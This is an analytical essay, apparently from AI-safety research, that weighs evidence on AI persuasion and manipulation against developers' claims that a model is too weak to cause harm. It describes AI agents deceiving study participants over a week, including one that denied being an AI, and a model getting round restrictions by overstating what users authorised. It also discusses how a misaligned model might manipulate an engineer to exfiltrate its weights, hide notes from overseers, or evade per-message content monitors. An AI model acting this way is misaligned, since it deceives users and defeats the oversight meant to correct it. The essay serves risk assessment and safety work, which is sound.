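Researchers at the University of Zurich tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness outside the laboratory on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. GPT-4o argued through anonymous accounts, and the people it argued with weren't told. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's written arguments against human ones in the style of the same forum, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. The gap is more than a standard deviation, although contractors' ratings and actual changes of mind are different measures.

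The model also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. None of the readers had agreed to take part in the study, which the researchers scrapped after a public backlash.

Linch agrees that the study was unethical and thinks this makes it more realistic, since an AI trying to seize power would lie too. Manipulation is hard to measure because responsible experimenters often can't use the techniques that matter most on people who haven't consented. Still, a percentile from an abandoned study is too weak to support a precise estimate of ability.

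The Zurich test also doesn't answer the objection about attention, since people go to ChangeMyView for counterarguments. But it does suggest that the effect doesn't depend on paying people or on their knowing they are in an experiment.

Most people who use an assistant know that it's an AI, and this could make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying to change it. Few people would argue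 hard about when to exercise, so the pattern may not hold for a request that feels risky.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

All of these models had instructions to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in chats where the user only wanted information or advice. They based the opening questions on popular posts from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations. They simulated 6,000 conversations, with five language models as the assistant and a separately prompted model as the user, who might be argumentative, upset or merely curious. For comparison, they told the assistant to be persuasive in some conversations. Another model checked the assistants' replies against a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

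It found at least one technique in 99.96% of the models' 7,657 replies and in 63.4% of 372 human comments on the same Reddit posts. The models' most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of their replies but only 22.6% of the human comments. People stirred up negative emotions or spoke from personal experience more often than the models did, and only people made threats. In conversations about mental health, more than half of the models' replies contained encouragement.

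The 99.96% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Giving a reason counts as an appeal to logic, so almost any helpful answer qualifies. Poungpeth and colleagues measured the techniques in the text and couldn't measure changes of mind, because the audit had no human users. The audit is more useful as a description of normal behaviour. If ordinary replies are already full of reasons, statistics and reassurance, a reply with a hidden purpose needn't look unusual.

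### Fraud and the people who have to answer

Fraud is a better guide than elections to what a model could get out of an employee, because a fraudster doesn't need to shift a group's average response. Phishing, or sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful links, can succeed against a whole company if one person falls for it. A response rate of 1.7% could therefore be enough for a fraudster, even though it would be very poor for a political canvasser.

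Fraudsters can also target people whose work requires them to listen. The AISI review mentions reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies. An employer who advertises a job has to read the applications and talk to candidates, so the fraudsters don't have to win the employer's attention first. Humans ran these schemes and chose the targets, and the reports don't show how much AI contributed to their success. But they show people using AI-made deception to gain the kind of inside access that a model on its own would lack.

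### Weak effects on elections, and on whom

The attention bottleneck is reassuring about only some threats. Suppose a misaligned model tried to turn the public against a law that would restrict it. It would have to reach millions of uninterested people, just as the campaigns did, and the midterms suggest that skill at arguing wouldn't help it much. A developer can fairly cite that evidence about mass persuasion.

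It doesn't help with a model whose users open the conversation themselves. For an engineer who works with a coding assistant all day, the first two factors in the formula above are close to one, so only the last factor can protect the company. Elections provide almost no evidence about that factor. The field experiment with the hidden instruction provides some, but that evidence concerns passing remarks on government payments rather than instructions that are part of the job.

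The experiments also don't show that a model could persuade someone to help build a weapon. Even a 21-point change in support for basic income is a change in what people say about a policy most of them had barely considered. Somebody who helps build a weapon has to keep at it for weeks or months and accept the risk of prison. A model might be very good at changing stated opinions and still be unable to win that kind of commitment.

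Linch rates AI's current persuasive ability on a rough scale of four levels: the median human, the median professional at their own job (salespeople selling, diplomats negotiating), the best humans, and superhuman persuasion. Linch's best guess, as of September 2026, is that AI is between the median human and the median professional. The experiments suggest the top of that range or above, and Linch thinks they may not show the models' full ability. But AI persuasion seems to have had much less reach and effect in the world than one would expect from professional-level skill, with some notable exceptions. Linch trusts this overall impression more than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

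Linch's estimate covers building relationships, capturing attention, inventing ideologies and persuading whole populations, as well as winning over one person in a chat. Current models are probably much better at some of these skills than at others, and an inability argument has to cover the skills that a particular route to harm would use. If that route is a text conversation with a willing user, a rating that also counts mass persuasion is likely to be too low. The lack of visible effects could mean that models are weak persuaders or that few people have seriously tried to use them to persuade.

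In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) again puts AI influence "well within the human range today", but thinks it could soon exceed that of the best humans and would be central to many of the earliest routes to AI takeover. Even the lower rating does little to support a developer's inability argument, because an average salesperson gets strangers to do things every working day.

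## Can a model be persuasive and technically weak at the same time?

An average salesperson can't break into a server, so a person can clearly be persuasive without being technically skilled. Language models may be different, since the same training produces all of their skills. If their persuasive and technical abilities rise together, a developer could skip persuasion tests and infer from a model's failure at hacking and laboratory work that it is weak in general, and therefore a weak persuader.

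This guess is safe only if the two kinds of score correlate closely across models and persuasion is hard to improve on its own. The second condition matters because an inability argument has to hold after elicitation.

### Single messages

Early evidence suggested that a model's persuasiveness depended little on its size. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. Larger models did better, but the gains shrank so quickly that the best models at the time barely beat models a tenth of their size. Most of the remaining advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. According to Bocconi University's summary, the relationship between size and persuasiveness disappeared when the researchers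 adjusted for this.

Writing a readable 200-word argument is easier than finding a flaw in a server. But when a model sends only one message, the reader can't reply with objections, so a more capable model has no chance to answer them better.

### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then studied conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political positions. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

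The researchers measured a model's size by the computation that went into pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Across all the models, each tenfold increase added about 1.59 points to the shift in opinion:

$$\text{extra shift} \approx 1.59 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{C_{\text{larger}}}{C_{\text{smaller}}}\right)$$

Here *C* is the amount of computation used to train each model. The cleanest comparison is between open models that the team gave identical chat training. The smallest, with half a billion parameters (another word for weights), shifted opinion by 1.2 points, which could be chance. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, shifted it by 8.7 points.

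Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which were probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, by 3.5 points. That gain is slightly more than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. It presumably came from post-training, which is everything a developer does after pre-training to shape how a model responds.

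The team then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, and it made no detectable difference. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the most promising one. The second experiment gave these results, from the tables that Hackenburg and colleagues published with the study:

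| Model | Training computation (Llama 3.1 8B = 1) | Shift without reward model (points) | Shift with reward model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | about 3 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | about 51 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 280 | 11.4 | 11.5 |

With the reward model, the smallest model in the table was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 is perhaps stronger evidence, because it came close to GPT-4o without the reward model. It is older, far worse at programming and mathematics, and used roughly a fifteenth of the computation. The formula puts GPT-4o 1.9 points ahead, but the measured gap was 0.2. The measured shift for each of these two models has a margin of error of more than a point, so the true gap could be larger.

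In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that "very small, widely-available models" can be fine-tuned to match massive ones. This slightly overstates the role of fine-tuning, which barely helped when applied to the small model itself. The gain came from using a much bigger reward model to choose among the small model's replies. But the small model wrote all of those replies, so it could already produce the more persuasive ones and only lacked a way to select them. A tester who left out the reward model would have missed a third of the effect.

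Prompting also had a sizeable effect. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that political scientists recommend did worse than that simple instruction, including moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point, whether the researchers put the participant's details in the prompt or used them in training. The team estimated that the best combination of all four would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

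### Persuasive and wrong

Changes that made the models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. An automated check of 466,769 claims rated 81% of them accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

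The falsehoods look like a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 was the most persuasive model even though more than 30% of its claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama.

A model that doesn't know much can still be persuasive, at least with members of the public discussing politics. An expert whose help the model needs may be harder to mislead. A microbiologist, for example, would probably notice if the model got the microbiology wrong.

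Another experiment had more success with training alone. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B on conspiracy websites until it stopped refusing requests to persuade, then trained it on persuasive arguments. In a study of 835 people, texts written by the model after both stages changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts written after the first stage alone. But texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral text, which conflicts with most other research, so the study is weak evidence on how small models compare with large ones.

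### Do persuasion scores follow capability scores?

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, come closest to testing the developer's guess. They ran nine published persuasion tests on 15 models, from a three-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. They also scored each model's general capability by averaging its results on two tests, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions. The table below gives the rank correlations between persuasion and capability for the eight reliable tests. A correlation of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

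| What the model had to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Win support for a social or political claim | 0.90 |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Make a human-written text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get a listener to say a secret codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
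| Con a listener into giving money | −0.04 |
| Convince a listener of a false fact | −0.57 |

The weaker models in the last row deceived people more often mostly because they were more willing to try. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false fact instead of defending it in 64% of its attempts. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the attempts that defended the falsehood, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%, and the more capable models generally ranked higher. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of the codeword game. These low scores reflect the models' propensity to deceive, so a developer would be wrong to read them as inability.

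Without refusals, persuasive ability does seem to rise with general capability. This supports the developer's guess, but most of the correlations are too weak to rely on when judging a particular model. Correlations of about 0.6, across models ranging from tiny to among the best available, allow many exceptions. The rankings also matched mainly at the bottom. Among the five models that the researchers accessed through company services, which included the most capable, the average correlation between pairs of persuasion tests was zero.

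No people took part in these conversations. GPT-4.1 mini was the listener in tests that needed one. The capability score included no hacking or laboratory tasks.

Experiments with people have also found exceptions. Chen and colleagues attribute chatbots' growing persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability. But in their August 2025 test on college tuition, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models, even though it had roughly doubled OpenAI o3's score on a broad exam of expert knowledge. It raised the share of supporters by 18.8 percentage points, slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4's 22.4.

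### Sounding convincing and arguing well

People may find a speaker persuasive even when the speaker argues badly. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* with PERSUASIO, a system that runs debates under formal rules. Each sentence counts as a move, such as making a claim, asking why or giving a reason. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own.

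Thirteen computer science students and nine AI set-ups, built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, held 192 debates about government intervention in health care, immigration and welfare. The researchers ranked the debaters by their results under the formal rules. They also showed pairs of debate excerpts to 3,234 people, who chose the more persuasive speaker in each pair.

The AI set-ups took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. But a student came first under the formal rules, and students held five of the top ten places in the published ranking. The set-up that readers found most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o with several cooperating agents and a database of arguments, came 13th out of 22, while the student they found least persuasive came tenth.

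If the finding holds up, a developer can't infer from a model's poor results on a reasoning test that it is unpersuasive. But the formal ranking may not measure reasoning well. Each AI debater judged for itself whether it had conceded, so a model that concedes easily would rank low however good its arguments were. Robinson and colleagues also used a single topic, ran no significance tests and did not measure whether readers changed their minds.

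### Which models does this concern?

The strongest models of late 2026 are not technically weak in general. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber results from December 2026 are one example of their technical strength. A broad inability argument therefore fails for these models even without considering persuasion.

Developers of smaller models, especially open-weight ones, have more reason to rely on the claim that their models are too weak to cause catastrophe. Once the weights are public, developers can't monitor or switch off a copy running on somebody else's computer, and they can't stop anyone from attaching a reward model to it or training away its refusals. The safety case for these models therefore depends more on a low hacking score, and the Llama results suggest that such a score does little to predict how persuasive they could become.

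A developer might also remove dangerous knowledge from an otherwise capable model, such as by keeping virology papers out of its training data. This could leave the model unable to design a pathogen but just as able to hold a conversation with a virologist. Without that knowledge, though, it might not know what to ask the virologist for or whether the virologist had done it properly. The removal therefore makes it harder for the model to get a pathogen made through a virologist, but a test of the model's virology knowledge doesn't measure how much harder.

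Even the most capable models can have this mismatch when a task requires physical access. A model with no robot to control can't grow a virus, turn a valve or carry a hard drive out of a building. A safety case that relies on this limitation also has to address whether the model could persuade people to do these things for it, since it may be the most persuasive model available.

### What a weak model might lack

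The experiments may measure the easy part of manipulation. Moving someone's opinion of a policy during a nine-minute chat takes little planning. Getting an engineer to misuse her access might require a model to work out what she believes, remember what it has told her and anticipate whom she will ask for advice. Planning, memory and an understanding of other minds are general abilities that plausibly improve along with skill at programming and science. On this view, a technically weak model could win arguments but would be poor at serious manipulation.

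Some evidence supports this. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were more persuasive than smaller ones, though the listener was another language model. DeepSeek-R1, one of the larger models, moved the listener by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale with a single message and by 1.27 over several rounds, so models may differ more when they have to respond to someone. The reward model in the *Levers* experiments also fits, because the small Llama relied on GPT-4o to predict how the listener would react.

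On the other hand, personalisation hardly helped in those experiments, so a model may not need to know much about a person to change their mind. Knowing someone's age and party also involves much less understanding of them than noticing that they have become suspicious.

The counter-view is probably right about very small models and elaborate schemes. A model that barely shifts opinion in a friendly chat is unlikely to run a long deception, and a developer could test for the missing abilities directly. But how much planning a model needs depends on the request. Many models may be unable to carry out a scheme that takes weeks, yet still able to send one plausible message about a failed backup to an engineer who expects such messages.

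## Can a model pursue a goal with people over many conversations?

The message about the failed backup either works within minutes or fails. But if the engineer is wary of odd requests, and copying the folder also requires a colleague's password, a model trying to get the weights would need sustained manipulation, which means influencing a person or group towards one goal over many conversations, days or weeks.

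Pursuing a goal with people over many conversations takes more than being persuasive once. The model has to remember what the engineer told it on Monday and what it told her, and still have the same aim on Friday after a dozen unrelated coding tasks. It should earn her trust before asking for anything, so most of the time it will look like a good assistant. If she turns down a request, it has to work out why and try something else that doesn't contradict its first story. It also has to give her colleague a compatible account in case the two of them talk to each other. Persuasion can last, which makes this easier. In the conspiracy-theory experiment, the effect of a single conversation was still there two months later.

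Products on sale in December 2026 provide some of these things. ChatGPT and several other chatbots can carry information from old conversations into new ones. Personal agents can also act without waiting for the user to write. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases unprompted, through accounts the user connects. Meta has a competing agent called Muse.

Coordinating across people is harder because a chatbot's memory is normally tied to one user's account. The copy of the model that talks to the engineer would have no information about the copy that talks to her colleague, unless both could read the same files or email. None of these products is meant to give the model a goal of its own.

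### A week with a false friend

The experiment closest to sustained manipulation comes from research on fraud. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, many of them trafficking victims. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and won their trust, with the help of scripts. Senior staff then took over to ask for money.

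All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an operation that had fully automated the trust-building. Insiders said the main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether a model could do that part of the job. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, spent at least 15 minutes a day chatting on WhatsApp with each of two partners, both of whom they thought were people. One was a university recruit with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent built from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic.

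Participants would have recognized an ordinary chatbot because it replies instantly in perfect paragraphs and never writes first, so the researchers built software around the models. Each morning the software assembled a prompt containing the agent's life story, its objectives, the day's agenda, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages. It split replies into short bursts, added typos and delays, and kept the agent offline at night. After a long silence, the agent sent a friendly message if a model judged that the participant would welcome one.

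On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the humans persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would rarely arise by chance). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and less certain for how reliable they thought their partner was (p = 0.076). Participants sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI.

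The agent managed this without being very consistent. It made mistakes such as forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself twice, but participants accepted excuses like being forgetful that day. One participant suspected it was an AI because its answers were so caring, but asked and believed the denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one, so there had been signs. People seem to forgive a friend's lapses easily, although an engineer might be less forgiving if the details of a server fault changed from day to day.

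The comparison with humans is weak evidence about professional manipulators. It rests on a difference of about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons. The human partners chatted as part of their regular jobs and lacked the months of practice a real scammer has.

The AI's own 46% matters more for an inability argument, because it means that two models that are now well out of date got nearly half of a group of strangers to install software after a week of talking to them. But the app was harmless, and the participants had agreed to talk every day. Nobody tested how many would have installed it if the AI had asked on the first day, so the experiment can't show how much the week of friendship contributed.

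Sustained manipulation is also hard to spot in any single message. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations and ran content filters on every turn. One filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of conversations from a simulated tax scam but only 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and all of those 2% were false alarms about innocent remarks. A developer who relies on a monitor to catch this kind of manipulation needs one that analyzes weeks of conversation together.

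### Attachment without a request

Researchers have followed much larger groups of chatbot users for a month at a time. These studies measured how attached people became to an AI that wasn't trying to get anything from them, so they are evidence about building trust rather than gaining compliance.

In a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), the first version of the paper, reported that the mode and type of conversation affected loneliness and emotional dependence. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, detected no significant effect of either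 the mode or the type of conversation.

The remaining finding was that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, which in the first version meant more loneliness, more dependence on the chatbot and less time with other people. This correlation doesn't show that the chatbot caused the harm, because people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to it more. A parallel OpenAI study used automated analysis of ChatGPT interactions, which Fortune (2025) put at nearly 40 million. It has the same problem, because nobody assigned those users to chat more or less.

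Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, because they randomised how warm the AI was. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

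In the first session, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on. Yet the sadness they reported when conversations ended rose over the month, and rose faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so a model doesn't need to be very friendly to produce them. Kirk and colleagues place the typical model released in 2025 a little over a quarter of the way from neutral to their warmest version.

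The most relevant measure is reliance, which includes acting on the AI's advice and wanting to bring it problems between sessions. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points, and the subject of the conversations had a larger effect. People who discussed personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher than people who discussed government policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The emotional group also became more willing to share personal information. Research reviewed in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) suggests that affirming replies encourage disclosure, which deepens reliance. Disclosure would also give a manipulative model more personal information to exploit.

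Giving the model access to earlier chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. A model can apparently get people to like it without remembering them, but it would still need some record of its lies to keep up a false story for weeks.

These effects are modest, but they came from ordinary conversations in which the model was not pursuing a goal. A scammer has to spend weeks building trust with a stranger, while a model that someone already uses as a daily assistant may gain some of that trust just by helping with everyday tasks.

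*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), an analysis of conversations with AI companions, describes people deferring to the AI even on emotional judgements, such as whether they were "overthinking" a worry about a partner. This matters for manipulation because people with doubts would normally ask someone else. If the engineer takes her doubts about a request to the assistant that made it, the assistant can talk her out of them. More extreme attachment was less common, and claims that only the AI could meet the person's needs appeared in about 7% of the transcripts.

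### A campaign with simulated people

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of the same underlying model, describes a test of a more complicated operation, but without human targets. The model had to run a political influence campaign for several simulated weeks on several simulated social media platforms, using tools for setting up accounts, posting and tracking results. The simulation banned accounts and limited their activity, so the model also had to recover from setbacks.

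The goal in one scenario was to discourage people from voting for a candidate, and in the other it was to inflame social divisions. Anthropic used a version of the model that had received less training to refuse harmful requests, because the normal version wouldn't take part.

At the hardest setting, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Claude Opus 5 had scored 23.5 and 26.0, and Anthropic had judged in July that it fell well short of the ability needed to run such an operation by itself. In April, Anthropic used an earlier version of the test, so those results aren't comparable with the later scores. On that version, Claude Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the criteria in one scenario and 42.1% in the other, and Anthropic concluded that it needed substantial human direction for most steps.

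The scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. To reach Tier 2, a model must be able to run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The model was scoring near the top of what the test could measure, and Claude had played all the social media users. Tests with simulated users can't show whether real people would come to trust the model, or whether a change in their beliefs would last. These are fair reasons not to announce that the model has crossed the threshold, but an inconclusive result also can't support a claim that the model lacks the ability.

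Gressel's agent worked on real people, but the researchers wrote its agenda. Mythos 5.1 had to organise a campaign and get around obstacles, but it did not interact with real people. An inability argument for a current model would need evidence about whether the model can plan its own approach to real people and revise it over weeks, which neither experiment tested.

### Does a model need a plan of its own?

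In both experiments, people supplied the goal. A developer could argue that a model left to itself would not keep a goal from one conversation to the next, because each chat starts afresh and a goal that appears in one setting may be absent in another. On this view, no present model would spend a month trying to influence an engineer, however persuasive it might be in each conversation.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no long-term strategic deception. It did find rare cases in which the model got around restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, but the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal.

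That is evidence about propensity, but an inability argument depends on whether a model with such a goal could retain it across conversations. A written note seems to be enough. The romance-baiting agent kept its aim for a week because software put the objectives back in its prompt every morning. Human scammers similarly use scripts and playbooks to keep a persona consistent when several operators play it.

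A model acting against its developer's wishes would have to leave its note where later copies would find it and people wouldn't, and a developer could still make the narrower claim that the model is unable to do this. A saved memory that the user can read is a poor hiding place, but an agent with access to email, documents and code has many other places to hide a note. Mythos 5.1 is also among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection. A developer could test whether a model can pass notes to itself undetected. Searching for the notes during deployment would also help, but that would be a control argument, not a claim about the model's ability.

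A goal that depends on the setting may also be more stable than it sounds. The engineer opens the same project every morning, so a goal that appears only in that project would appear every time she worked on it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assesses pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and acknowledges that context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

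Steady pressure on people doesn't even require a note, because every copy of a model has the same weights, so a disposition that comes from training can affect all of its conversations. Linch calls persuasion *metastrategic* when some process above the individual AI, such as training, has shaped its dispositions. The AI needn't be planning anything. Linch's examples are sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users) and a model whose values bias which facts it presents. Training on user feedback could produce such a disposition without anyone intending it.

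Suppose a coding model leans slightly towards recommending wider access for AI agents. The number of extra approvals is roughly

$$\text{extra approvals} = N \times \Delta p$$

where *N* is the number of conversations in which the question comes up and Δ*p* is the increase in the chance that the user says yes. With a million such conversations and an increase of half a percentage point, 5,000 more people would grant the access. None of the copies would have planned this or known about the others. Users can supply continuity as well, for example by organising to keep a particular model available.

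In the experiment with the hidden instructions, the assistant's slant had little effect unless the conversation was already about the slanted topic. A shared disposition is therefore likely to matter most for subjects that come up in ordinary work, which for a coding agent include permissions.

Copies that don't communicate also can't do some things a planner can, such as notice that the engineer refused yesterday, agree on a story for her colleague, or time two requests to fit together. And a bias shared by every copy is easier to catch than a secret plan, because testers can ask the model the same question thousands of times and measure which way its answers lean.

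## How much could a few susceptible or well-placed users matter?

Multiplying the number of users by an average effect, as in the example of the coding model and its 5,000 extra approvals, works when the harm comes from many people each doing a little, but it can be badly misleading when one person could do the damage alone. Suppose one model makes each of a million users one point more willing, on a 0–100 scale, to do what an AI asks. A second model raises ten of those users from 0 to 100 and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.001 points, a thousandth of the first model's and far too small for a persuasion experiment to detect. But the second model is more dangerous if one of those ten people runs a power grid.

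An inability argument therefore has to consider how many users are both susceptible (the model could get them to do the harmful thing) and well placed to do it.

### The arithmetic of rare users

If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people who have both is

$$E = N \times s \times w$$

where *N* is the number of users, *s* is the share who are susceptible and *w* is the share who are well placed.

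OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If the 2025 share still holds and applies to all of them, it comes to roughly 840,000 people.

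These signs do not measure how ready someone is to act for a model. Someone in a psychotic episode may be afraid of the chatbot or too unwell to follow instructions, and a healthy person may be glad to help it. The figure also includes people who show signs whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them. OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. OpenAI's later post, *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), gives no newer percentage.

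*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* used hospital records and found chatbot-related worsening in 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis. The paper describes this as converging with OpenAI's figure, but OpenAI reported a share of users rather than patients, so the two numbers could be close by coincidence.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would now be about 1.8 million people. Attachment seems closer to what a manipulative model would need, since people do favours for those they are attached to. The estimate still doesn't measure what these users would do, and the two groups overlap.

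The share who are well placed depends on the harm. Suppose it is one user in 100,000, or 12,000 people. Taking 0.07% as a stand-in for the susceptible share gives

$$E = 1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0007 \times 0.00001 = 8.4$$

The example shows only that applying two very small shares to a billion users can still leave at least one person. The figure of eight people is not a forecast, because one of the shares is invented and the other measures something else.

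The traits may well be related, in which case the right formula is

$$E = N \times w \times P(\text{susceptible} \mid \text{well placed})$$

If well-placed people are a tenth as likely as other users to be susceptible, the expected number falls to 0.84. If they are three times as likely, it rises to 25. Written with the correlation *r* between the two traits, the formula becomes

$$E = N\left[\,sw + r\sqrt{s(1-s)\,w(1-w)}\,\right]$$

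and the answer turns out to be extremely sensitive. A correlation of just 0.001 raises the expected number from 8 to about 109, while a correlation of −0.00008 brings it almost to zero. A survey would need millions of respondents to tell either of these from no correlation at all. So a developer can't settle the question by saying that the two traits are "basically unrelated".

Susceptibility also depends on the request. Hardly anyone would knowingly help to release a virus, but a large share of engineers might run a sensible-looking command from the model after a failed backup. If one in ten of the 12,000 well-placed users would do so, that is 1,200 people, and they need not be ill, lonely or fond of the model.

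Restricting access to a model helps less than the drop in user numbers suggests. If an AI company kept a model for its own 3,000 employees, a tenth of whom could access the weights, the same susceptible share would give an expected 0.21 dangerous matches. The number of users would fall by a factor of 400,000, but the expected number of dangerous matches would fall by a factor of only 40, because employees are so much better placed than the public.

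### People who let Claude decide

Real conversations give some idea of how often people hand their judgement to a model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. After a smaller model had screened out irrelevant conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for their potential to disempower the user. *Reality distortion* covers things like confirming a delusion. *Value judgement distortion* means that the user leaves moral judgements to the model, and *action distortion* means that the user lets it make or script personal decisions. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

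| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These figures can't replace *s* in the formula because they are shares of conversations, and one troubled person might account for dozens of conversations. Still, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

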